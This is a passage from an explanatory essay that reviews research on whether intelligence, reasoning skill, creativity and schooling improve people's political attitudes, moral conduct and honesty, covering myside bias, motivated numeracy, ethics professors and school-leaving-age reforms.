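This is unusually good evidence of causation for such a question, but it has weaknesses. The genetic estimate for the combined scale was 0.54, about twice the estimate from comparing siblings, and Edwards and colleagues think their genetic estimates are probably too high. The sample gave them only a 40% chance of detecting an effect of the size they expected, and in small samples the estimates that reach statistical significance tend to be inflated. A genetic variant associated with high IQ might also influence political views through something other than IQ.

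We also can't assume that intelligence would have the same effect elsewhere. More intelligent people in Minnesota were further left on economic questions too, whereas Jedinger and Burger found the opposite on average. Edwards and colleagues speculate that intelligent people who moved left over social issues in the 2010s then adopted their new allies' economic views. As an older example of people following their party, they cite Republican activists, whose support for price controls rose from 37% to 82% after President Nixon introduced them.

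Rafael Ahlskog's study of Swedish twins, described in PsyPost's *How childhood class alters the genetic pathways of political ideology*, raises another doubt. Ahlskog compared the twins' polygenic scores for cognitive performance with their answers to more than 30 policy questions, and found that the effect of the score on economic views reversed with class background. One explanation is that intelligent people are better at seeing which policies would benefit people like them. In that case, their economic views reflect their interests and can't be treated as a guide to what is fair.

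### Better views or just different ones?

Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that even if intelligence changes people's political views, it may not improve those views. Intelligent people might reach their views by learning more facts, which would count in favor of those views. But they might also be better at noticing which opinions are prestigious.

The Institute for Futures Studies, a Swedish research institute, has described a project to test the theory that public opinion gradually becomes more liberal because people hear and accept moral arguments. According to this theory, more intelligent people change their minds sooner because they find the arguments easier to understand. The gap in opinion between more and less intelligent people should then shrink as everyone else catches up. The theory would also suggest that intelligence improves people's values, as long as the arguments are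 good.

But a gap could also appear and then shrink if intelligent people were just quicker to adopt fashionable opinions. PsyPost's *Intelligence predicts progressive views but only after college* (2026) describes a sample of parents in which the link between intelligence and progressive views was stronger among those with more schooling. Those with more schooling might have met better arguments at college or learned which views their classmates and professors respected.

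The lower level of racism among more intelligent people is the best evidence here for better values, because we can condemn racism without first asking what intelligent people think of it. But some people who express less racism may have learned only that racist answers are embarrassing. Support for the free speech of disliked groups is also some evidence of better values. Views on taxes, tradition or purity show only that intelligent people's values differ from other people's.

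It matters a great deal for idealization whether intelligent people follow arguments or fashion. If they adopt better views because they understand the arguments for them, making someone more intelligent could correct prejudices that everyone around him shares. If they mainly adopt respectable views faster than others do, greater intelligence might just help a man in a racist society express his racism more articulately.

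## Does skill in reasoning correct bias or defend it?

Whether intelligent people follow good arguments depends partly on what they use reasoning for. On one view, people use slow reasoning to catch the mistakes of quick intuition. If so, people who are good at slow reasoning should be less biased.

A rival view is that people reason mainly to support conclusions they have already reached. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that most moral judgments come from quick intuitions and that people look for reasons afterwards. In 2011, Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed that humans evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to judge their arguments. If so, skill in reasoning might make people better at defending their views without making those views more likely to be right.

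### Myside bias

Myside bias means judging evidence and arguments more favorably when they support what one already believes. Researchers measure it by comparing how people treat the two sides of a question. For example, they might tell people that a year at university costs $12,000, of which students pay about $3,500 and taxpayers the rest, then ask them to write arguments for and against making students pay the full cost. Someone who opposes the change and writes five arguments against it and two for it has a myside bias score of three.

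*Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) reviewed studies of myside bias and concluded that it has very little to do with intelligence. In some of the studies, people criticized flawed experiments that either supported or contradicted their opinions. Those with higher verbal ability wrote better criticisms of both kinds of experiment, but they favored their own side as much as everyone else.

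In another study, one group read that a particular German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill people in other vehicles, and 78% wanted the United States to ban it. A second group read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, an American car, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. People above the median for intelligence were as biased as those below it. Familiarity may explain some of the gap, since only the second group learned the car's name and some of them may have known people who drove one. But it doesn't explain why intelligence made no difference.

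Most participants in this research were university students, and their narrow range of ability could hide a correlation. Stanovich and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that several of the correlations were zero, not just small. Favoring one's own side can also be reasonable, since someone with good evidence for a view has some reason to doubt a study that contradicts it.

Intelligence does help when people know they should set their beliefs aside. For example, the argument "All things that are smoked are good for the health; cigarettes are smoked; therefore, cigarettes are good for the health" has a false conclusion that follows from its premises. When researchers tell people to assume the premises and judge only the logic, more intelligent people do better. Nobody gives this instruction in ordinary arguments, and intelligent people seem no more likely than others to set their beliefs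 aside without it.

Skilled reasoners may also underestimate their own bias. People tend to think they are less biased than others, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. In 2012, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found that this blind spot was larger in people who scored higher on measures of cognitive sophistication, such as ability tests and questionnaires about enjoying thought. They also tested people for some of the biases, and how biased people were had little to do with the size of their blind spot. This suggests that the high scorers' larger blind spot wasn't just accurate self-knowledge. Still, most biases are less common among more able people, as a commenter points out in the LessWrong discussion *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, although the magazine article took the study to mean the opposite.

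### Do numerate people defend their politics better?

These studies suggest that reasoning ability does little to reduce myside bias. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, reported something worse, that skill with numbers makes people more biased about politics. They tested the numeracy of 1,111 American adults, meaning their ability and inclination to reason with numbers, and then showed each of them the results of a fictional experiment in a two-by-two table. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* illustrates the problem with these figures:

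| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

The right method is to compare proportions. Crime decreased in 75 of the 298 cities with gun control (25%) but in only 21 of the 128 without it (16%), so these figures favor gun control. Most people instead take one of two shortcuts and conclude that gun control increases crime. Some look only at the top row and see that crime increased in far more cities than it decreased in. Others compare the 223 cities with gun control where crime increased with the 107 without it. The first shortcut ignores the cities without gun control, which show how crime was changing anyway, and the second ignores that there are fewer than half as many of them.

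Kahan and colleagues wrote four versions of the problem. Two were about whether a new skin cream made rashes better or worse, and two were about whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns made crime fall or rise. Within each pair they kept the numbers the same and swapped the column headings, which reversed the correct answer. Each person saw only one version.

Overall, 59% of people got the answer wrong. Among the most numerate tenth, 75% read the skin-cream table correctly, but only 57% read the handgun table correctly. Politics made no meaningful difference to how well people read the skin-cream table. On the handgun table, liberal Democrats did better when the figures showed that the ban reduced crime, and conservative Republicans did better when the figures showed that the ban increased it.

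This political gap was larger among more numerate people. Kahan and colleagues estimated that, among people who had answered three numeracy questions correctly, those whose side the figures supported were 25 percentage points more likely to get the right answer than those whose side the figures undermined. The gap was 45 points among people who had answered seven correctly. Being numerate raised the chance of a correct answer by 21 points for conservatives and 32 for liberals when the answer suited them, but by only 3 and 11 points when it didn't.

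Kahan and colleagues think that numerate people do the harder calculation only when the shortcut gives an answer they dislike. A numerate liberal who sees the table above would notice that it seems to count against gun control, check the proportions and find that it doesn't. A numerate conservative would accept the first impression. They add that reasoning this way may be in a person's interest, because one citizen's opinion about guns has almost no effect on crime, while an opinion his friends dislike can lose him their trust.

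However, the estimate was imprecise, with a difference between the two gaps of 20 points and a margin of error of 16. The cause might also be prior beliefs about the facts rather than political loyalty. Someone who has read that gun bans rarely work has a reason to double-check a table that suggests they do. One unexpected result suggests that prior beliefs mattered. People with average political views were 26 points more likely to get the right answer when the table showed that the ban increased crime. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people of all political views expected the ban to be ineffective.

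### Has the numeracy finding held up?

Other researchers have mostly failed to reproduce the claim about numerate people. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, cite one success, six failures and three mixed results from earlier independent studies. The success was *I'll See It When I Believe It* (Nurse and Grant, 2019), a study of views on climate change in Australia. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (2019), Connor, Sullivan and colleagues gave 746 Western Europeans a version of the task about immigration. Participants' political views biased their answers, but the numerate participants were no more polarized than the others.

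The original researchers had a reasonable defense. When an early replication failed, Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), questioned whether it had tested the effect convincingly. Kahan and Peters also argued that small convenience samples might miss an effect that exists among typical Americans.

Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel, after one of the original researchers agreed that the panel was representative enough. They registered their plan in advance, kept the original numbers in the table and added four topics: health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes. People were 9 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, and this bias remained after adjusting for prior beliefs. But numeracy improved accuracy by almost the same amount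 whether or not the answer suited their politics (coefficients of 0.111 and 0.110).

On gun control, the original topic, the results leaned in the opposite direction. A congenial answer improved accuracy by 19 points among the less numerate half and by only 2 points among the more numerate half, but this difference was not statistically significant. Only the results on taxation resembled the original pattern, and they weren't significant either.

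This is much stronger evidence than the original experiment, so we should no longer accept that numerate people are generally more biased in reading political data, though they may still be on particular topics or in particular countries. The new results also don't show that numeracy removes the bias. Across all five topics, the numerate made fewer mistakes but favored their own side about as much as others did, much like the people with high verbal ability who criticized flawed experiments.

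Making the problem easier may do more to reduce the bias. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, asked people whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns had increased or decreased support for Islamic extremism. People again did better when the correct answer fitted their ideology. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced this bias only slightly, but adding percentages to the table they were shown reduced it substantially. So at least some of the bias comes from people relying on their opinions when a calculation is too much trouble, and they are more willing to accept an unwelcome answer when they can see it directly.

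Surveys can still find that people with higher cognitive ability are more divided. PsyPost's *Study finds coronavirus-related polarization is stronger among people higher in cognitive ability* describes one such survey, of 1,267 Americans early in the pandemic. But the reason may be that more able people follow the news more closely and know what their own side thinks, an explanation Cassario and colleagues suggested for political dislikes. Such a survey doesn't show whether they reasoned badly about evidence in front of them.

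### Do ethics professors behave better?

If reasoning about morality improves conduct, people who do it for a living should behave better. For *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 philosophers in other fields and 167 professors in other departments. They asked about opinions and conduct on eight matters: voting, giving to charity, eating meat, keeping in touch with one's mother, donating blood and organs, answering students' e-mails, paying dues to academic societies and answering surveys honestly. They could also check what people actually did on some of these.

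The ethicists had somewhat stricter moral opinions. But *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel, 2011), which announced a draft of the study, reported that they did not behave significantly better than both comparison groups on any issue. They also weren't consistently better at living up to their own opinions. Compared with the other groups, their conduct matched their opinions most closely on voting and least closely on charity.

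The direct measures matter because professors' accounts of their own behavior can be inaccurate, as the e-mail test shows. Schwitzgebel and Rust sent the professors messages that appeared to come from students. According to BioEdge, a bioethics news site, ethicists answered 62% of them and professors outside philosophy 58%, not a significant difference. Professors who claimed to answer at least 98% of students' e-mails answered about 64% of the test messages.

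Schönegger and Wagner (2019), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again had stricter opinions than other professors but generally behaved no better and were no more consistent. They were, however, more likely to be vegetarian.

Haidt has called an exaggerated faith in the power of reason "the rationalist delusion", and Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, say that their findings challenge the idea that reasoning has much power over moral conduct. However, everyone in the comparison was an academic, so even the control groups probably reasoned a great deal. People who struggle to behave well might also be more drawn to ethics, in which case studying it could have improved them without making them better than their colleagues. Finally, professors who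 respond to such surveys may be more conscientious than those who don't. When Hou, Ding and Yu (2022), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, approached 4,482 professors for a similar study in mainland China, they received only 368 responses.

### The meat-ethics classes

An experiment can avoid the bias that arises when people choose whether to study ethics. In a 2013 review, *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel found only four usable studies of conduct, two about honesty in the laboratory and two about donations to student charities. They suggested that ethics teaching had no overall effect on conduct, but he thought there was too little evidence to conclude anything.

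In a 2020 paper also called *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. The students read an article on their topic, could watch a related video, and discussed the topic in a small group for 50 minutes. The meat group's article was a defense of vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels. The researchers measured what students bought, so they didn't have to rely on students' reports of their diets.

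Studying the ethics of meat changed what students bought. According to preliminary figures in Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior*, meat's share of spending on campus meal plans fell from 52% to 45% among students who studied the topic, with no sign of a rebound over two months. If all the students spent similar amounts, this relative drop of about 13% could mean that about one in eight gave up meat entirely or that everyone cut back a little.

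A 7-point change is impressive for one article and one discussion, but it's hard to know whether the argument caused it. Some students may have been upset by the video, and others may have noticed that their classmates or teaching assistant disapproved of meat. Schwitzgebel and colleagues tried to separate some of these influences in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021). All 730 students read Rachels and took part in a discussion, but only half watched a video with footage of factory farms. Students again ate less meat afterwards. This design can isolate the effect of the video, but it can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of discussing it with other people.

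### When does reasoning change what people do?

An argument could more easily change the students' behavior. Some may never have heard a serious argument against eating meat. They could respond with a specific change at their next meal, and a meatless lunch is a small sacrifice. Professors already know that they should answer students' e-mails, so training in ethics adds little. When they don't answer, it is more likely because they have too many e-mails, and a better argument wouldn't change that.

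This explanation fits the German-speaking ethicists, who were more often vegetarian, but it doesn't easily explain the American ones. They knew the arguments about meat at least as well as the students did, but they weren't significantly better than their colleagues on this issue either. Perhaps an argument has the most influence soon after people hear it, particularly if they discuss it with others, and that influence fades over the years. The purchase data cover only two months, so they can't rule this out. It's also possible that the professors had settled habits and the students didn't.

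The studies of bias also suggest that motivation matters. Intelligent people can set their opinions aside when asked to, and many people accept unwelcome figures when the answer is easy to see. Without such a request or an easy answer, skill in reasoning doesn't seem to make people want to question their own side, and some people use that skill to find excuses for cheating.

Even when reasoning changes behavior, the change is only as good as the argument. Someone who thinks eating meat is harmless will not count the students' new diet as a moral improvement. An equally persuasive class on why we owe nothing to strangers might have reduced what students gave to charity.

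## Do creative people find it easier to justify dishonesty?

A salesman who claims a family dinner as a business expense might tell himself that he did mention work over dessert. Psychologists call this a self-serving justification, a reason that lets a person break a rule for gain and still think of himself as honest. If people cheat only as much as they can justify, those who are good at inventing justifications should cheat more. Creative people are likely candidates, because creativity is the ability to produce new and useful ideas, which could include excuses for cheating.

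Creativity overlaps only slightly with intelligence. *Creative thinking does not promote dishonesty* (Reis, Pfister and colleagues, 2023) cites meta-analyses in which intelligence correlated at 0.25 with divergent thinking (coming up with many different ideas) and at 0.16 with creative achievement. So even if intelligent people cheat slightly less than others, creative people might cheat more.

### Cheating a little

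The suspicion that creative people find it easier to justify dishonesty draws on a theory that Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely set out in *The Dishonesty of Honest People* (2008). They argued that people want money but also want to think well of themselves, so they cheat up to the point where they would have to admit to being dishonest. On this account, a better excuse lets people cheat more before they reach that point.

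People often cheat less than they could. In the Zurich die-rolling experiment, for example, some falsely claimed four francs when they could have claimed five. But they may only have wanted to avoid looking like liars, which they could do without having an excuse for lying.

The 2008 paper also provides weak support for its own theory. In its best-known experiment, people recalled either the Ten Commandments or ten books, then had a chance to cheat on number puzzles. Those who recalled the commandments claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer puzzles, supposedly because the reminder made cheating harder to excuse. In the main analysis of a 25-laboratory replication published in 2018, people who recalled the commandments claimed 0.11 *more* puzzles, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The journal issued an expression of concern in 2024 about whether the results could be replicated, according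 to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*.

### An excuse from an extra roll

Shaul Shalvi, Jason Dana and colleagues tested the theory more directly in *Justified Ethicality* (2011) by giving some people an excuse. Everyone rolled a die under a cup and earned more for reporting a higher number. One group rolled three times, supposedly to check that the die was fair, but was told to report only the first roll. Another group rolled once.

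People who rolled three times lied more, and their reports looked as if many of them had picked their best roll. The chance of rolling a six on the first roll is 1/6, or about 17%, but the chance of at least one six in three rolls is 1 − (5/6)³, or about 42%. Honest reports would average 3.5, while reports of the best of three rolls would average almost 5.

Shalvi and colleagues think that seeing a six on a later roll made it easier to claim one. In support, they found that people judged a lie less unethical when the reported number had come up on a roll that didn't count. The liar can tell himself that he did roll a six, even though that roll didn't count. Forgetting which roll came first wouldn't explain the high reports, since forgetful people would report low later rolls as often as high ones.

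The result also suggests another reading of the Zurich experiment, in which people were invited to keep rolling. Some of those who falsely claimed four francs may have rolled a four on a later throw and felt better about claiming it than about inventing a five.

But nobody needed to be creative to use this excuse, because the extra rolls supplied it. Creativity should matter most when people have to think of their own excuse.

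### Do people need time to think of an excuse?

Shalvi, Orly Eldar and Yoella Bereby-Meyer found in *Honesty Requires Time (and Lack of Justifications)* (2012) that people who had to report a die roll quickly lied more than those who could take their time. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people had to think of an excuse before lying. There was little sign of lying when people had time to think and had rolled only once, which left them without a ready excuse. They concluded that people's first impulse is to take the money and that resisting it takes time. However, other researchers repeated the single-roll experiment twice, in a paper published in 2020, and did not find that time pressure increased lying.

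Köbis, Verschuere and colleagues (2019) combined many experiments that pushed people to rely on intuition, for example by hurrying them or giving them something else to think about, in *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty*. Their analysis of how many people lied covered 73 comparisons and 12,711 people, and their analysis of how much people lied covered 50 comparisons and 6,473 people.

The effect of intuition on lying depended on the victim. When the victim was abstract, such as the experimenter's budget, relying on intuition raised the odds of lying by about 46%. If 30% of people would otherwise lie, about 38% would when relying on intuition. When a lie hurt a concrete person, such as another participant who would lose money, intuition had no significant effect. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people have a selfish impulse to lie and an impulse not to hurt anyone, and that the two cancel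 out when people can picture the victim.

This is only a possible explanation, since few of the experiments had a concrete victim and the results varied widely. Reis and colleagues also cite two studies in which keeping people's minds busy made them more honest. But the evidence doesn't fit the idea that people generally lie only after working out an excuse. At least when the victim is abstract, thinking seems to restrain some people more than it helps others to rationalize.

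### Where the claim about creative people came from

The claim that creative people are more dishonest became well known through Gino and Ariely (2012), in *The Dark Side of Creativity*. They proposed that creative people find it easier to justify what they do and so behave less ethically, and they reported five experiments:

- *Experiment 1.* People with more creative personalities cheated more, and creativity predicted cheating better than intelligence did.
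- *Experiment 2.* People cheated more after a task meant to put them in a creative frame of mind.
- *Experiments 3 and 4.* Creativity went with cheating because it made people better able to justify cheating.
- *Experiment 5.* The effect of the creative frame of mind depended on how creative people were to begin with.

Scientific American's *Creativity Linked to Rule Bending* describes one of the cheating tasks. People circled their answers on a multiple-choice test and then copied them onto an answer sheet that already showed the correct answers. They were paid for each correct answer, so they could earn more by marking the correct answers instead of their own.

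Even if we accept the data, the experiments have weaknesses. Reis and colleagues note that the groups in Experiments 2 and 3 had only about 40 to 56 people each, and small groups make false positives more likely. Gino and Ariely had people unscramble sentences to make them think creatively. Other researchers have failed to replicate several well-known findings that relied on this technique.

### The retraction and the dispute

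A more serious reason for caution is that a related paper has since been retracted. *Evil Genius?*, published by Gino and Scott Wiltermuth in 2014, argued that the influence also runs the other way and that behaving dishonestly makes people more creative. *Psychological Science* retracted it in 2023 at Harvard's request, along with another of Gino's papers (Fortune, 2023).

In one of the paper's experiments, 178 people had a chance to cheat on a virtual coin toss and then had one minute to list creative uses for a newspaper. Those who cheated listed 8.3 uses on average, compared with 6.5 for the others. In *Data Falsificada (Part 3)*, a post on their blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2023) examined a copy of the data they received from Gino. Someone had sorted the spreadsheet by whether people cheated and then by how many uses they listed. All 135 people who didn't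 cheat were in order, but 13 of the 43 cheaters were out of place, including one with 13 uses who came between people with 4 and 5.

The bloggers concluded that someone had changed these 13 numbers after sorting the data. When they replaced each number with one that fitted its position, the difference between cheaters and others was no longer statistically significant. They also wrote that, as far as they knew, none of Gino's co-authors had helped collect the data in the studies they questioned.

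Gino denies any misconduct. According to Poets&Quants' *Francesca Gino’s Best Case Against The Harvard Business School* (2025), she attributes the discrepancies to simple errors, such as hitting the wrong keys in a spreadsheet, or to Harvard misinterpreting the data. She sued Harvard in 2023, and the university revoked her tenure in 2025.

On November 2, 2026, a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight of Francesca Gino's claims but emphasized that he was not deciding whether she had committed research misconduct, according to Chavez (2026), in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*. Gino has since asked him to reconsider her breach of contract claim. Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026), in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*, report that the case has no final judgment. Harvard's defamation counterclaim, which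 alleges that Gino gave it a falsified dataset in her defense, is also undecided.

The 2012 paper on creativity was not one of the four papers that Data Colada questioned in its 2023 series, and it seems not to have been retracted or given an expression of concern. Problems in one paper don't prove problems in another. But it is unclear who collected the data for the 2012 paper or whether anyone could still check them. Six of Gino's co-authors set up a project to answer such questions about 138 of her papers. Bazerman, Minson and colleagues explain in *About 'Many Co-Authors'* that the project publishes only what each co-author declares about the data and doesn't judge whether the findings are sound.

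Retraction Watch reports that journals have retracted two of Ariely's papers, including one on dishonesty that he wrote with Gino and others. He has denied fabricating data. Evidence for a link between creativity and dishonesty therefore has to come from other researchers.

### Do creative people cheat more in other studies?

Martin Storme, Pinar Celik and Nils Myszkowski combined 36 studies with 6,783 people in a meta-analysis published in 2021. They found a weak positive link between creativity and unethical behavior, but only in studies that measured the behavior objectively. Questionnaires about people's own behavior showed no clear link.

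Finding the link in objective measures of cheating would normally count in its favor, since people may lie on questionnaires about lying. But Gino and Ariely also measured cheating objectively, so including their experiments would inflate that result. When a link is weak, removing a few studies can matter a lot. As an invented example, suppose that 20 equally large studies have an average correlation of 0.15, and that five doubtful ones average 0.35. The other 15 then average only 0.08. The real link might survive such a check, but the meta-analysis came out before the 2023 retraction. Until someone repeats it without the doubtful studies, it is weak evidence that creative people cheat more.

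Karolina Ścigała, Christoph Schild and Ingo Zettler tested the proposed mechanism in *Doing justice to creative justifications* (2020). They found that creative people produced more and better justifications for both unethical and ethical acts. A creative person who finds a wallet may think of several reasons to keep it and just as many to return it, but being good at thinking of reasons doesn't determine which of them he will act on.

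The same researchers studied actual cheating in *Dark, gray, or bright creativity?* (2022). According to Reis and colleagues, people who considered themselves creative were more likely to give dishonest answers, while people who did better on objective measures of creativity were less likely to.

One possible reason is that people who exaggerate their creativity on a questionnaire also exaggerate their winnings in cheating tasks. Modesty is part of honesty-humility, and people who score low on that trait are more likely to lie in these tasks. An apparent link between self-reported creativity and dishonesty could therefore be due to boastfulness.

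### What happens when people are made to think creatively?

We can't tell from a correlation whether creative thinking causes cheating, so Reis and colleagues ran an experiment with 450 adults online. Each person thought of a number from 1 to 8 and wrote it on paper, which nobody could check. The screen then showed a random number, and anyone who reported a match earned an extra 50 pence.

People then spent about ten minutes on one of three tasks. One group listed uses for a pen and a bottle, which requires divergent thinking. Another looked for a word that linked three others, such as "gold" for "fish", "mine" and "rush". This requires convergent thinking, or narrowing many possibilities to one answer. The control group sorted labels by a fixed rule. Everyone then played the number game again.

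We can estimate how many people lied from the paper's regression results. The regression constant, −1.02, is the logarithm of the odds of claiming a match in the first game, which gives a probability of about 26.5%. Adding the coefficient for the second game, 0.95, raises the log odds to −0.07, a probability of about 48%. By chance, only one person in eight, or 12.5%, should have had a match.

Subtracting 12.5% gives the share of all participants who lied. To find how many lied among those without a match, we can rearrange the earlier formula for cheating tasks. If *c* is the share who claimed a match, the answer is

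(*c* − 0.125) / 0.875

| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed a match | 26.5% | 48% |
| Lied, out of everyone | 14% | 36% |
| Lied, out of those without a match | 16% | 41% |

Lying more than doubled, but it rose by about the same amount in all the groups. Reis and colleagues found no credible evidence that creative thinking made a difference. They also tested people's verbal creativity by asking them to name ten words as different from one another as possible. The scores did not predict cheating.

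This is the best experimental evidence here on creative thinking and cheating, but its estimate is imprecise. The regression estimates imply that creative thinking multiplied the odds of claiming a match by about 1.13 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.6 to 2.0). If 48% of people would claim a match after the sorting task, the share after a creative task could plausibly be from 37% to 65%. So the experiment doesn't support the claim that creative thinking encourages cheating, but it can't rule out a fairly large effect in either direction.

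Looking for a word that links three others was probably also harder than sorting labels. If mental effort makes people more honest, this difference could have hidden an effect of creativity. Reis and colleagues also suggest that creative thinking might give some people excuses to lie and others reasons to be honest, which would leave no difference on average.

Lying may have increased overall because people felt less bad about it the second time, only then realized how easy it was, or thought the experimenters wanted them to claim the bonus. A change in anyone's intelligence or character was probably not the cause, since the increase took only about ten minutes.

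What a person wants may matter more than how inventive they are. Reis and colleagues cite a study of employees in which creativity was linked to misconduct at work only among those who cared little about being moral. A single study like this is not strong evidence, but it fits the finding that creative people are also better at justifying ethical acts. Inventiveness might help an employee find a way to keep a promise or a better excuse for breaking it, depending on whether they care about keeping it.

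## Does schooling make people more tolerant?

People with more schooling tend to express more tolerant attitudes, particularly toward immigrants and ethnic minorities. *What is the Liberalizing Potential of Higher Education?* (Eger, Hjerm and Velásquez, 2025) describes this link as one of the most consistent findings on the subject. The link is also fairly strong. *Education and Anti-Immigration Attitudes* (Cavaille and Marshall) found that, among 54,007 Europeans, the share who wanted their country to admit few or no immigrants was about 4 percentage points lower for each extra year of schooling. At that rate, the share would be about 25 points lower among people with 16 years of schooling than among people with 10.

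There are three main explanations for why educated people seem more tolerant. School may make people more tolerant by teaching them about other groups or giving them practice in weighing arguments. Tolerant people may stay in school longer, perhaps because parents who encourage tolerance also encourage studying. Or educated people may be as prejudiced as others but better at hiding it.

Only the first explanation suggests that learning improves people's attitudes. Mass schooling is the closest thing we have to a large trial of helping people know more and think better, so whether that explanation is right matters for idealization.

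### What a change in the school-leaving age can tell us

Researchers can't keep random children in school for an extra year, but governments have sometimes done something similar by raising the school-leaving age. Suppose a country raises it from 14 to 15 for everyone born from 1950 onward. People born in 1949 and 1950 grow up in almost the same world, but the law requires only the younger group to stay in school until 15. Decades later, researchers can compare the two groups' answers to a survey. People born later may be more tolerant anyway, so researchers estimate the trend on each side of the cutoff and look for a sudden jump at the cutoff itself.

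Suppose the reform adds 0.3 years of schooling on average and cuts hostile answers about immigrants by 3 percentage points. The average rises by only 0.3 years because most students would have stayed until 15 without the law. Out of every 100 people, 70 are unaffected and 30 stay for one more year. The three missing hostile answers must come from those 30, so the effect of an extra year is

−3 points / 0.3 years = −10 points per year

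This calculation depends on four assumptions:

- *The reform raised schooling.* If hardly anyone stayed longer, the researchers are dividing by a number close to zero, and the result means little.
- *Nothing else changed at the cutoff.* If the government rewrote the history syllabus for the same children, the new syllabus might explain the jump.
- *The reform affected attitudes only through the extra schooling.* This would be false if the reform crowded classrooms and changed the experience of students who would have stayed anyway.
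- *Nobody left school earlier because of the reform.* Otherwise the average would mix people who gained schooling with people who lost it.

Even if all four hold, the estimate applies only to people who would have left school at the first opportunity, and it does not measure the effect of university. The division also magnifies errors. If something unrelated to the reform lowered hostile answers by one point, the estimated effect of a year of schooling would be off by more than three points.

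### Reforms across Europe

Cavaille and Marshall applied this design to six reforms in Denmark, France, Great Britain, the Netherlands and Sweden. The reforms added about 0.3 years of schooling on average. People who had to stay in school longer were less opposed to immigration as adults, less likely to think immigration made their country a worse place to live, and less likely to feel close to a far-right party.

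Most of this result came from Denmark, France and the Netherlands, so Cavaille and Marshall checked it against other surveys. In one of them, about half of the French respondents thought both that there were too many immigrant workers and that immigrants should adopt French customs. That share was 5.5 percentage points lower among people affected by the French reform. But the share who thought there were too many immigrant workers was only 2.4 points lower, which could be due to chance.

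A large British survey from 2014 to 2018 showed no effect of the 1972 reform on views of immigration or of the anti-immigration party UKIP, but this is weak evidence that schooling made no difference, because the reform changed how long only about one student in ten stayed in school. It raised the share who stayed until 16 from about 85% to 95%. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average liking for UKIP fell by 0.075 points, with a margin of error of about 0.27. Dividing by 0.1, the share of students affected, gives a fall of 0.75 points among the people whom the law kept in school, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 3.4 points to a rise of 1.9.

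d’Hombres and Nunziata (2015), in *Wish You Were Here?*, examined reforms in 12 Western European countries and found a large effect. They compared people born up to seven years before or after each cutoff, about 22,000 in total. The reforms added 0.35 years of schooling on average. An extra year made people 8.8 points more likely to say that their country should admit some or many immigrants of their own ethnic group, and 10 points more likely to say so about immigrants from poor countries outside Europe. In ordinary comparisons between people with more and less schooling, the difference was only 2.3 to 2.6 points per year.

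The estimated effect of schooling is almost four times as large as the plain correlation, even though removing other influences should usually make the estimate smaller. d'Hombres and Nunziata think the extra year has an unusually large effect on people who would have left school early, because they are more exposed to any harm from immigration and tend to be more hostile to it. They also tested invented reforms with random dates and found no effect on attitudes.

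But Cavaille and Marshall found little sign that the reforms raised schooling in seven of the 12 countries. These seven make up about half of the sample, and the table shows the estimates of the changes at the cutoff in each of them.

| Country | Change in years of schooling | Change in share wanting few or no immigrants (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | +0.08 | +1 |
| Finland | −0.44 | +7 |
| Germany | −0.05 | −3 |
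| Greece | +0.26 | +3 |
| Italy | −0.28 | −9 |
| Portugal | +0.40 | −1 |
| Spain | −0.05 | −8 |

None of the changes in schooling is statistically significant. In Belgium, for example, the leaving age rose from 14 to 18, but schools had already been encouraging students to stay, and students could complete the final years part-time. Hostility fell most in Italy and Spain, where schooling seems not to have risen at all. Something else probably changed attitudes there, or the changes are noise, so the figure of 10 points per year is hard to trust. The finding from the six stronger reforms doesn't depend on these countries.

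### Germany and Norway

West German states added a ninth year of compulsory schooling at different times, from Hamburg in 1949 to Bavaria in 1969, so researchers can compare people born in the same year who grew up under different rules. Margaryan, Paul and Siedler (2018), in *Does Education Affect Attitudes Towards Immigration?*, estimated that an extra year of schooling reduced the share of people who were "very concerned" about immigration by 6.3 percentage points, compared with an average of 30%. The simple correlation between schooling and concern was smaller, at 4.4 points per year. Adult children whose mothers had an extra year of schooling were also 6.8 points less likely to be very concerned.

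A weakness of this study is that Margaryan and colleagues inferred how long people had spent in school from their qualifications. They assumed that people who finished the lowest type of secondary school had eight years of schooling before the reform and nine after it, which gave an average increase of 0.54 years. Cavaille and Marshall looked at years of schooling in a different survey and found no increase from the same reform, and their margin of error rules out one as large as 0.54 years. Some of their respondents may have moved between states since childhood, which would make the comparison less accurate. But if few people gained a year, something other than schooling may have made people affected by the reform less worried about immigration.

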